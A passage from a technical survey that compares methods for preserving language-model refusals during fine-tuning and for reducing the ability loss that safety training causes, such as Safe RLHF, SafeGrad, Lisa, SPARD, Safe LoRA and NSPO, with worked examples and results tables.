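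*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes an agent that runs only policies that are safe under every plausible model. Such an agent can't discover a good policy if every path to it from the initial safe policies passes through unsafe ones.

### Constrained training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost constraint. Annotators judge separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is more harmful, and they also label each answer as safe or unsafe. One network learns from these judgments to predict a reward for helpfulness, and another learns to predict a cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The language model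 is then trained to maximize the expected reward subject to the constraint that the expected cost is at or below zero. A multiplier sets how heavily violations are penalized.

Because the constraint applies to the average, safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 98 answers have a cost of −1 and two have a cost of 40, the average is −0.18, which meets the limit even though 2 percent of the answers are seriously harmful.

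The cost is also a learned estimate and may be wrong. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the objective used in training can differ from the one that matters in deployment because of human biases, modeling errors or changes in the data. Their method trains a policy against the worst objective in a set around the estimated one. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning is a special case in which the set contains different multipliers. The same method can cover errors in the cost. If the true cost of any answer may exceed the prediction by up to 0.2, training against the worst case amounts to lowering the limit on the predicted cost from 0 to −0.2.

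Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that their main algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the worst case. The proof requires the objective to be strongly concave in the uncertain quantities. A standard Lagrangian is linear in its multipliers, so it meets this condition only with an added curved term. In an experiment on safety training for a language model, the algorithm converged as the theory predicts. Convergence doesn't show that the model's answers are safe, because their safety depends on whether the set contains the true objective.

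A margin of 0.2 helps only if the cost model's errors are that small. If its training data contained no examples of some kind of harmful answer, the cost model might give such answers a cost of −1. If they also earn a high reward, training the language model can make them more common while the measured cost stays below the limit. A confidence set could avoid this by assigning a high cost to unfamiliar answers, with refusal as the known safe policy. But in the finite setting of Li and colleagues, estimates improve as the agent repeats the same actions in the same states, and a language model rarely gives the same long answer to the same prompt twice.

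## Using a safety loss to correct fine-tuning steps

Safe RLHF limits a cost that a separate network predicts. Several methods for fine-tuning a language model on a customer's data use a simpler signal, the model's loss on a stored set of harmful requests with safe answers. The methods below compute this safety loss during training and use its gradient to correct the updates.

### Harmful and harmless data both weaken refusals

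Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, most of which asked whether a film review was positive. The attack success rate reached 34.9 percent when 5 percent of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers, and 51.0 percent when 10 percent were. Accuracy on the reviews was about 94 percent in both cases, so a developer who tested only that task would not notice the damage to safety.

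Harmless data can weaken safety just as much. Guo and colleagues raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2 to 75.4 percent by fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary instruction examples. This training also damaged the model more generally, lowering its MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, attack success was 2.4 percent after 100 examples and 44.8 percent after 5,000.

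Fine-tuning damages safety more when the gradient for the new task points against the gradient for safety, but it can cause damage without this conflict. When Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 examples that conflicted least by one measure, attack success still reached 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for random examples. Yi and colleagues found that the cosine of the angle between the two gradients was 0.02 for harmless data, which means almost no conflict, and −0.16 when all the data were harmful.

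A safety-trained model starts near a minimum of its safety loss, where the safety gradient is almost zero, so the fine-tuning gradient has little to conflict with. A finite fine-tuning step can still raise the safety loss, because the loss curves upward around the minimum. Measuring the safety loss after the step would reveal an increase that comparing the gradients beforehand would not.

### Mixing in safe examples

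The simplest remedy is to add safe examples to the customer's data. Training on n task examples and m safe ones minimizes nL_new + mL_safe, which amounts to minimizing

L_new + (m/n) L_safe.

Mixing safe examples into the fine-tuning data is equivalent to adding a fixed penalty on the safety loss, and the share of safe examples sets the penalty's weight. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that a share of about 5 percent is often enough for a model to answer about 95 percent of toxic prompts safely.

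That weight can be too small when the task data are harmful. When Yi and colleagues mixed in 100 safe examples, attack success was 3.1 percent with 50 harmful examples in the data, but 37.5 percent with 250.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that as more safe examples are added, the safety gains shrink and the model refuses more harmless requests. The quality of the examples also matters. In *DataRx* (2026), raising the share of safe examples from the BeaverTails dataset made models less safe after training on arithmetic, whereas a few examples from another dataset, Aegis, improved safety considerably.

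Entesari and Fazlyab ran into a similar problem. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 BeaverTails answers labeled as safe, but the share of harmful answers rose from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. When they then fine-tuned the model on arithmetic, the constraint kept the share close to that higher level, at 79.4 percent, rather than the original one.

### Lisa

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between the two datasets instead of mixing them. By default, Lisa trains for 100 steps on safety examples and then for 900 on the task. A proximal term in each phase penalizes moving away from the weights that the other phase left:

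1. v ← the minimizer of L_safe(v) + (ρ/2)‖v − w‖²
2. w ← the minimizer of L_new(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − v‖²

This is like ADMM, but without the running total u and with a safety loss instead of a constraint set. Without u, nothing forces the two copies of the weights to agree. For example, if the safety loss is ½w², the new loss is ½(w − 3)², and ρ = 3, the phases settle into a cycle in which the safety phase ends at 1.29 and the task phase at 1.71. A larger ρ brings both closer to 1.5, where the sum of the losses is smallest.

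Huang and colleagues prove convergence when ρ exceeds a bound on the curvature of the losses. In the limit, the safety gradient after the first phase cancels the task gradient after the second, as in the example (1.29 − 1.29 = 0). The theorem contains no threshold for the safety loss. A developer can strengthen the protection by raising ρ but can't use ρ to specify how safe the model must remain.

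Much of Lisa's protection comes from staying close to the starting weights. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on film reviews with between 0 and 30 percent harmful data and averaged the results:

| Training | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Proximal term only, no safety examples | 32.5% | 87.0% |
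| Both (Lisa) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

The proximal term alone gave the safest model, but it also held back learning of the task.

### SafeGrad

SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, compares the gradients at every step. Let g_new be the task gradient and g the safety gradient. If g_new·g is negative, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part, as A-GEM does, and adds a multiple of the safety gradient:

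g_new − ((g_new·g)/‖g‖²) g + ρg.

The sum of the first two terms is perpendicular to g, so to first order only the last term changes the safety loss, and a step of size η lowers it by ηρ‖g‖². A-GEM lacks that term, so to first order it would leave the loss unchanged. At a cosine of −0.16, the projection removes only 2.6 percent of the task gradient's squared length.

When the data is harmless, SafeGrad has hardly any conflict to remove. The term ρg then has to provide most of the protection, so SafeGrad works much like a fixed penalty.

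SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the current model's. Each example is more informative under this loss because it compares the probabilities of all possible next words, while the usual loss uses only the probability of the word in the stored answer. With ten safety examples, attacks succeeded 4.6 percent of the time under the KL loss and 31.5 percent under the usual loss.

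In Yi and colleagues' tests on film reviews, attack success under SafeGrad stayed between 3.3 and 4.4 percent as the share of harmful data rose from 5 to 25 percent. Under Lisa, it rose from 13.1 to 44.5 percent. When 20 percent of the data was harmful, attack success was 11.7 percent for SafeGrad with the usual loss and 32.7 percent for mixing. But SafeGrad gives the safety gradient a weight of 1 at every step, while mixing 100 safe examples with 1,000 others gives it about 0.1. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the projection from that of the larger weight.

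### SPARD's alternating step

SPARD, which Chen and colleagues introduced in May 2026, corrects the weights after each task step:

1. Take a step on a batch of task examples, from w to w⁺.
2. Draw a batch of safety examples and compute its loss ℓ at w⁺.
3. If ℓ is at most τ, keep w⁺.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient g of this loss and move to w⁺ − αg.

The coefficient α comes from the half-space formula in the first section, applied to the linear approximation of the safety loss. Moving to w⁺ − λg lowers this approximation by λ‖g‖², so the smallest λ that brings it down to τ is

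λ = (ℓ − τ)/‖g‖².

SPARD sets α to the smaller of this value and a fixed cap. Without the cap, λ acts as a weight on the safety loss that adjusts at every step, unlike the constant weight in a fixed penalty.

### The effect of the cap

Suppose the safety loss after a task step is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 and ‖g‖² is 4. The full projection uses a coefficient of 0.3/4 = 0.075, which lowers the linearized loss to 0.2. Chen and colleagues set the cap on this coefficient equal to the learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, in their experiments. The capped correction lowers the linearized loss by 4 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0002, so removing the excess of 0.3 would take 1,500 such corrections. ‖g‖² would have to be at least 6,000 to complete the projection in one step.

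When the cap applies, the correction is an ordinary gradient step on the safety loss with the same learning rate as the task step. The two steps together then approximate gradient descent on

L_new + max(0, L_safe − τ),

which is a fixed penalty with a weight of 1 that switches off below the threshold. The weight may be too small. In the earlier example with the new loss ½(w − 3)² and the limit w ≤ 1, full projections return w to 1 after every step. With capped corrections and small steps, w settles near 2, where the task step and the correction cancel.

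Chen and colleagues list "guaranteed feasibility" as an advantage of the method and specify that it holds to first order. Because the correction is capped, it may not satisfy even the linearized constraint. They argue that any remaining excess leads to further corrections at later steps. This is true, but the safety loss falls only if the corrections reduce it by more than the task steps increase it. They acknowledge that they have no global convergence guarantee for the safety constraint.

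The optimizer complicates these calculations. The published algorithm uses plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient. Chen and colleagues do not say whether it also rescales the correction. If it does, the correction could be much stronger than the cap would otherwise allow. For example, if the gradient is spread evenly over a million weights, each entry has size 0.002. Moving every weight by 5 × 10⁻⁵ against its gradient entry would lower the linearized loss by 0.1 instead of 0.0002. But if the entries are uneven, the rescaled move would no longer point toward the nearest point of the half-space. If AdamW rescales only the task steps, those steps could do far more damage than a capped correction can repair.

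The safety batch held a single example, so each check covers only that one. Suppose nine of ten safety examples have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has a loss of 3.1. The average is 0.4, twice the threshold, but nine out of ten checks pass. When SPARD draws the tenth example, it corrects for that example's loss without offsetting it against the low losses on the others. Over many steps, the method therefore penalizes each example's excess over the threshold separately, which is stricter than capping the average.

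### Results on arithmetic

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K math problems and other similar problems. They ran the experiment with each of four harmful datasets, adding harmful examples equal to 10 percent of the math data. Another language model rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a rating above 2 counted as a successful attack. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with the extra training time for Qwen.

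| Method | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: math accuracy | Llama: attack success | Llama: math accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 19.0% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 62.3% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 72.3% | – |
| Mixing in 3% safe examples | 73.6% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 72.2% | 3% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 54% |
| Lisa | 19.1% | 78.5% | 24.2% | 65.0% | 10% |
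| SPARD | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 71.2% | 8% |

Lisa left Qwen about as safe as it was before fine-tuning, but the model learned almost no arithmetic. SPARD kept most of the gain in accuracy and made both models safer than they were at the start, so it added safety training as well as preserving their existing safety. The safe examples, the harmful examples and the test requests all came from the same datasets, which favors methods that train on the safe examples.

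SPARD also had the lowest attack success rate when Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, instead of using LoRA. Its rate was 17.4 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for SafeGrad and 69.0 percent for Lisa. On a code-writing task with Qwen-2.5-7B, SPARD reduced the rate from 65.2 to 14.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues found Lisa safer than SafeGrad on Qwen, but Yi and colleagues found SafeGrad safer on all three models they tested, including Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, which may have weakened SafeGrad's first-order protection. Entesari and Fazlyab, who developed neither method, compared the two on three models and three tasks, with half the data harmful. Models trained with SafeGrad gave a smaller share of harmful answers in eight of the nine comparisons, although some differences were tiny.

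### Projection compared with a fixed penalty

Chen and colleagues' most direct comparison uses the same safe examples in two ways. Attack success on Qwen was 74.9 percent when they mixed the examples into the training data and 9.5 percent when SPARD used them for corrections. SPARD selects safe examples for relevance and variety, but this explains only part of its advantage, since attack success was still only 15.9 percent when it used randomly chosen examples.

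In these results, correcting after every step works much better than mixing in a few safety examples. The projection formula may not be the reason, because SPARD draws a safety example at every step, while mixing uses only about three for every 100 task examples. Isolating the formula's effect would require a comparison with training that adds a fixed multiple of the safety loss at every step, using the same examples.

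The cap also undermines the claim that SPARD needs no penalty weight. When Chen and colleagues removed the cap, average attack success on Qwen fell from 9.5 to 5.0 percent, but math accuracy also fell, from 85.8 to 81.9 percent. The cap must therefore have limited many corrections. A developer has to choose the cap to balance safety against the task, as with a penalty weight. Even with the cap, SPARD keeps its threshold, which leaves the task step unchanged when the sampled safety loss is low enough.

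Entesari and Fazlyab's method comes closer to a full projection. They set their constant κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so with plain gradient descent, each step brings the linearized constraint back to its limit, with no cap. When Qwen-3.5-4B was fine-tuned on arithmetic with 5 percent harmful data, their method reduced harmful answers from 47.0 to 38.6 percent. But accuracy was 39.5 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, so the method improved safety but hurt task performance, as SPARD did without its cap. It also roughly doubled the time per step, because it computes a gradient on ten safety examples at each one.

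They also enforced the same constraint with a multiplier, which avoids the separate gradient computation. The multiplier's accuracy was within two percentage points of the projection's on all three tasks. The projection led to fewer harmful answers than the multiplier on arithmetic and news classification, and about the same number on film reviews.

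## Confining weight updates to a chosen subspace

SPARD and SafeGrad measure a safety loss throughout fine-tuning. Other methods confine weight updates to a subspace, usually chosen before training starts. Some protect refusals while a model learns a customer's task, and others protect general ability while a model learns to refuse.

### Keeping updates along the alignment direction

Developers of open models often release two versions, a base model that only predicts text and an aligned model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. For each layer, the difference between the two weight matrices, V = W_aligned − W_base, is the change made by alignment training. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and Yu, 2024) uses V to correct a model after fine-tuning. The method requires both sets of weights but no safety data.

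Let ΔW be the change that LoRA training made to a layer. The exact version of Safe LoRA replaces it with ĈΔW, where

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

projects onto the column space of V, the set of output changes that V can produce. A version that is about 250 times faster to compute uses C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ instead, where ‖V‖² is the sum of V's squared entries. To preserve what the model has learned, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW only in layers where the cosine between ΔW and its projection falls below a threshold. *Safe LoRA* reports that this meant projecting about 11 percent of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

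The exact formula cannot usefully constrain the update when V is square, as it is in the layers that Safe LoRA adapts in Llama-2-7B. If V has full rank, its column space contains every possible output change, so Ĉ is the identity and leaves the update unchanged. If V has lower rank, VᵀV has no inverse, so the formula is undefined.

In the faster formula, C multiplies the part of the update along each singular direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value. Applying C twice gives a different result from applying it once, so C isn't a projection. For a square matrix, the average of these factors equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If that size is 0.001, C removes nearly all of the update along a typical direction. The faster version may therefore protect safety mainly by returning the selected layers almost to their aligned weights.

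In one test, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and projected the weight updates in every layer. On a scale from 1 to 5, harmfulness was 1.06 with C and 1.18 with Ĉ. With a full-rank V and exact arithmetic, Ĉ would have left the harmful update unchanged, so its score must have another explanation, such as rounding errors in the inverse.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the same idea during training. With d as the weight difference between the aligned and base models, they minimize

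L_new + λ‖(I − d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ)ΔW‖²,

which penalizes movement off the alignment direction. They found that Llama-2-7B stayed safe over a wide range of movement along d, but quickly became unsafe along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning update. That harmful direction had a cosine of only about 0.0006 with d, so they treat everything perpendicular to d as potentially harmful.

The cosine is weak evidence for this, because unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a layer with 16.8 million weights typically have a cosine of around 0.0002, so a harmless update would probably be nearly perpendicular to d as well. If d is a single long vector, the penalty restrains every direction except one, much like the proximal term in Lisa.

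AsFT nevertheless did well in tests on news classification, where between 0 and 20 percent of the fine-tuning data was harmful. On average, 4.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 6.8 percent for Safe LoRA and 21.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Its average task accuracy was 83.8 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for Safe LoRA and 83.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

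Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the parts of an update that lie outside the alignment subspace instead of removing them. They find the directions that hold 95 percent of V's energy on the output side and on the input side, and build a projector for each, P_L and P_R. These split ΔW into four perpendicular parts. CSULoRA keeps P_LΔWP_R, which lies within V's main directions on both sides, and multiplies every other part b by

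1/(1 + E_b/E_ref).

Here E_b is the part's squared length, and E_ref is the squared length of P_LΔWP_R plus 5 percent of the whole update's squared length. For example, if P_LΔWP_R has a squared length of 10 and the other parts have 20, 20 and 50, then E_ref is 15 and the method multiplies the other parts by 0.43, 0.43 and 0.23. The factor never falls below 1/21, so some of every part remains. Like Safe LoRA, CSULoRA works on a finished adapter and needs only the base and aligned weights.

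### Keeping updates away from harmful-prompt features

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, point out that Safe LoRA can't be used when the base model is unavailable. They instead run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the aligned model. Let X hold a layer's inputs on this text, and let the columns of U be the main singular vectors of its outputs WX. SaLoRA inserts a fixed matrix after the trained LoRA matrices B and A, so that the adapter computes

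(I − UUᵀ)BA.

The adapter then can't add anything along the output directions that the layer mainly uses for harmful prompts. This is a weaker constraint than keeping the layer's outputs for those prompts unchanged. Suppose the layer's original output for a harmful prompt is (1, 0) and U contains that direction. Fine-tuning can't change the first entry, but it could turn the output into (1, 5), and later layers may respond to that quite differently.

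*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* uses coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), a method that projects on the input side instead. It builds a projector ÛÛᵀ as AlphaEdit does, but from a layer's inputs on harmful prompts that the model refuses. Replacing ΔW with ΔWÛÛᵀ leaves the outputs on those prompts nearly unchanged.

During fine-tuning, CWAC adds a penalty on changes in the model's internal features linked to refusal. The penalty is the squared difference between these features' current and original values on harmful prompts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state with a few features from a large set, identifies which features are linked to refusal. It was trained on about 100 million tokens of text, 70 percent of it from harmful prompts that the model refused.

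A constraint can also protect a single direction. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction in a model's internal states mediates refusal. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) uses a similar direction in guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless. This direction is the difference between the model's average internal states on harmful and harmless inputs, and the method gives it extra weight so that it dominates the protected subspace. The method computes the subspace once, from the original model, and holds it fixed during fine-tuning.

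If r is a unit vector in such a direction, replacing ΔW with (I − rrᵀ)ΔW keeps a layer's weight update from changing its output along r. This holds for every input, so the layer also can't unlearn an unnecessary refusal along r.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared several of these methods on 20,000 training examples, 5 percent of them harmful. The table shows attack success, along with accuracy at following explicit instructions, the skill the other examples taught.

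| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

With the same threshold, Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but not on Llama. SaLoRA helped somewhat on Llama and not at all on Gemma, but it had only 64 safety examples instead of about 300. CSULoRA was the safest on both models. The comparison didn't test shrinking the whole update by a similar amount regardless of direction, so it doesn't show that the alignment subspace matters.

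### Protecting general ability during safety training

Safety training can itself damage a model's other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, reduce it with a method called OGPSA. They compute the gradient of the loss on a small set of examples for each ability they want to protect, and turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of U. OGPSA then replaces the safety gradient g with

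g − UUᵀg.

To first order, this leaves the reference losses unchanged, whereas A-GEM would let them fall. The main experiments protected two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. In a test of different sample sizes, 100 to 200 examples per direction were enough.

In safety training, the model first imitated safe answers and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). SimpleQA tests how accurately the model answers short factual questions, IFEval tests how well it follows explicit instructions, and StrongReject and WildChat measure safety. Higher scores are better on all four.

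| Model | Training | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before safety training | 3.33 | 64.33 | 44.83 | 16.0 |
| | Without projection | 0.53 | 51.94 | 95.53 | 65.8 |
| | OGPSA | 3.03 | 63.96 | 97.14 | 63.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Before safety training | 1.90 | 67.28 | 56.59 | 15.8 |
| | Without projection | 0.28 | 43.25 | 99.87 | 59.4 |
| | OGPSA | 3.28 | 57.67 | 94.48 | 45.8 |

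On Qwen, OGPSA recovered most of the loss on SimpleQA and nearly all of it on IFEval, with little effect on safety. However, Qwen's MMLU score fell from 73.5 to 70.6 with OGPSA, but only to 72.1 without projection. On Llama, OGPSA recovered part of the loss on IFEval, but safety on WildChat clearly declined.

Training with only the first stage took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection and 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA. It took 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in.

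Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, project the updates made during reinforcement learning for safety. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Their method, NSPO, multiplies every policy gradient by the same kind of projector ÛÛᵀ that CWAC uses. It computes this projector once, before training, from each layer's inputs on 1,000 general examples from common sense, math and coding, with an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.0005.

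For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 13.8 to 0.5 percent on HarmBench and from 41.9 to 19.5 percent on SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests. Accuracy on GSM8K was 81.7 percent before safety training and 82.0 percent after. The safety training used no general examples beyond those that defined the projector. Llama3-8B also became safer, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, dropped from 96.2 to 93.2 percent.

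Niu and colleagues also trained the model without the projection. It became safe but lost much of its general ability. A standard penalty for moving away from the original model's answers prevented most of that loss but made the safety training less effective. NSPO uses the projection instead of this penalty.

The number of general examples controls a similar trade-off. As Niu and colleagues raised it from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined, because each added example can shrink the space left for safety training.

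### Can opposite rules both protect safety?

Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA favor the directions in which alignment training changed the weights, while SaLoRA and CWAC avoid the directions that the aligned model uses on harmful prompts. Both rules can work in the same model because the first defines its subspace from weight changes and the second from a layer's inputs or outputs.

For example, suppose a layer has two weights and one output, and the model refuses whenever the output is positive. Every harmful prompt produces the input (1, 0). The base weights are (−1, 0) and the aligned weights are (1, 1), so the alignment direction is (2, 1). If training must leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged, only the second weight can change, and the model keeps refusing. If training must follow the alignment direction, a forward step of half its length changes the aligned weights to (2, 1.5), and the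 model still refuses.

Moving backward by the full length, however, gives (−1, 0), the base model, which does not refuse. A subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite, so Safe LoRA's exact projection keeps in full an update that completely undoes the alignment, and AsFT does not penalize it. Methods that follow the alignment direction depend on task training not pushing the weights backward along it.

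The two rules also suit different tasks. If a task needs to change the second weight, the rule that keeps the output for (1, 0) fixed allows all of that change. Projecting the same change onto the alignment direction keeps only a fifth of its squared length.

### The case against a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that no linear subspace contains only safety. They tested two candidate subspaces in five Llama and Qwen models. One came from the difference between the aligned and base models, and the other from how the base model changed when trained only on safe answers.

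Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on either math problems or harmful answers. The main directions of the candidate subspaces held about the same share of each update. Keeping only the part of the math update along these directions raised accuracy more than keeping an equally large part along random directions, and doing the same with the harmful update raised harmfulness more. They conclude that any training has a strong effect along these directions.

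They then fine-tuned on math data mixed with 20 percent harmful examples. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the full update raised math accuracy from 61 to 73 percent and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the alignment directions gave 65 percent accuracy and 1.69 harmfulness, while a random subspace of the same size gave 64 percent and 1.57. The alignment directions therefore gave one more point of accuracy but more harm than the random subspace, the opposite of what Safe LoRA's premise implies.

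The main directions of harmful updates overlapped more with those of math updates than with those of alignment updates. If safety had its own subspace, the reverse should be true, because harmful training and alignment would both act on that subspace, in opposite directions. Similarly, the models' internal states for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for math prompts.

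The evidence from internal states is limited because overlap measures only how similar the directions spanned by two groups are, not where the groups lie. If harmful prompts all sit at +1 on an axis and harmless ones at −1, they span the same line, yet a single threshold separates them perfectly. Shared subspaces therefore don't rule out a refusal direction.

The tests on weights also remove components from finished updates. A method that constrains training instead allows the optimizer to search for another solution within the allowed directions. The results are therefore stronger evidence against Safe LoRA than against SaLoRA or CWAC, which act during training.

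The CSULoRA results also conflict with the claim that filtering a finished update loses as much usefulness as it gains in safety. On Llama, CSULoRA kept 60 percent of the improvement in instruction following while bringing attack success below its original level. On Gemma, it kept all of the improvement. But these results may not require a separate safety subspace. Shrinking an update enough might restore refusals, while the new skill fades more gradually.

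Guo and colleagues provide evidence that safety depends on fewer directions than other abilities. They measured how sensitive a model's answers are to weight changes in different directions. The strongest direction in each weight matrix accounted for 49 percent of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science questions. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings, because the directions that matter most for safety can also matter for other abilities.

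### Curvature can carry training out of a safe region

Even if a safety subspace exists, a task gradient that starts out perpendicular to it may not stay that way. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the path of gradient descent after a short training time t as

w(t) − w₀ ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg,

where g is the gradient of the new loss at the start and H is its matrix of second derivatives. If g has no component in the safety-sensitive subspace but Hg does, the weights drift into that subspace in proportion to t². The safety loss rises with the square of the drift, so early damage grows at least in proportion to t⁴.

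For example, let the new loss be −a − ab and the safety loss ½b², with both weights starting at zero. The first step changes only a. But once a is positive, increasing b also lowers the new loss, so b grows too, reaching about t²/2 after training time t. The safety loss is then about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates into a null space gives only temporary protection. Their theorem does not prove this, because it describes training without projection. In the example, removing the b component from every step keeps both b and the safety loss at zero.

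They also write that a projection fails unless it follows the sensitive subspace as it changes, which is a more serious concern. Suppose the safety loss is instead ½(b − a²/2)². At the start, b is still the only sensitive direction. If a fixed projection holds b at zero while a grows to t, the safety loss still rises to t⁴/8, because the projection keeps the model on a straight line while the safe weights lie along the curve b = a²/2.

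The paper's main experiments confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they do not test projected training. In full fine-tuning, updates that overlapped more with these directions generally did more damage, but this did not hold for LoRA. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature term Hg, which they think would take too much computation. Some fine-tuning did no measurable damage. For example, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 for harmfulness before LoRA training on 100 arithmetic problems and 1.10 afterwards.

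Guo and colleagues found that the sensitive directions change in strength during training. Alignment lowered the peak sensitivity of refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, that sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's matrices, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. A subspace chosen before training may therefore miss directions that become important later.

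In OGPSA, Sun and colleagues directly tested the effect of an outdated subspace. When they trained Qwen with DPO, the SimpleQA score was 1.57 without projection and 1.50 with a fixed subspace. Updating the subspace every five steps raised the score to 3.35. Yet NSPO preserved most abilities with a fixed projector.

One likely reason is that OGPSA's protection is based on gradients, which change as the weights move, while NSPO's is based on layer inputs and doesn't depend on small steps. The two papers used different training methods and mostly different tests of ability, so the comparison is only suggestive.

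### Constraining weights and activations together

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* argues that constraining either weights or activations alone is not enough. Consider a layer with weights W, input h and output f(Wh). If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, the output changes by approximately

f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀),

where W₀ and h₀ are the original values and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A constraint on ΔW controls only the second term. With a weight of 2, for example, an input that shifts from 1 to 1.5 raises Wh from 2 to 3 even though the weight is unchanged. A constraint on activations keeps Δh small for the reference prompts but leaves the weights free, so the output can change a lot for other prompts.

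However, if an exact projection protected every layer and all other parameters stayed fixed, Δh would be zero on the protected prompts, as in null-space training, and the activation penalty would add nothing there. The penalty matters in CWAC because CWAC's projection covers only the output matrices of the feed-forward layers and allows small errors. For example, fine-tuning can still change the attention layers, which can shift the inputs to the protected matrices.

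*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* reports that CWAC had the lowest harmful scores of the methods it compared on four models. This is evidence that the two constraints work well together in practice, but the guarantee still covers only the stored prompts.

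## When the constraint is estimated from samples

A developer who protects a model's refusals wants to preserve them on prompts outside the stored sample too. But the constraint is estimated from that finite sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different constraint. The effect of this variation depends on whether the method estimates a subspace or a cap on a loss.

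### How much leaks through a projection

Let x be a random input to a layer, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over all the inputs that the developer wants to protect. A projected weight change ΔP shifts the layer's output by ΔPx. The squared length of this shift is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ΔPxxᵀPΔᵀ. Averaging over x replaces xxᵀ with Σ, so the expected disturbance is

E‖ΔPx‖² = tr(ΔPΣPΔᵀ).

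Each eigenvalue of Σ is the average energy of the inputs along its eigenvector. If P keeps some eigenvectors and removes the others, the expected disturbance is the sum, over the kept eigenvectors, of the eigenvalue times the squared size of the update along that eigenvector.

Few directions have exactly zero energy, so a method needs a cutoff below which it treats a direction as free. For example, a layer may have five input directions with energies 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the new task may require a change of size 1 along each.

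| Cutoff | Free directions | Expected disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.111 |
| No projection | 5 | 11.111 |

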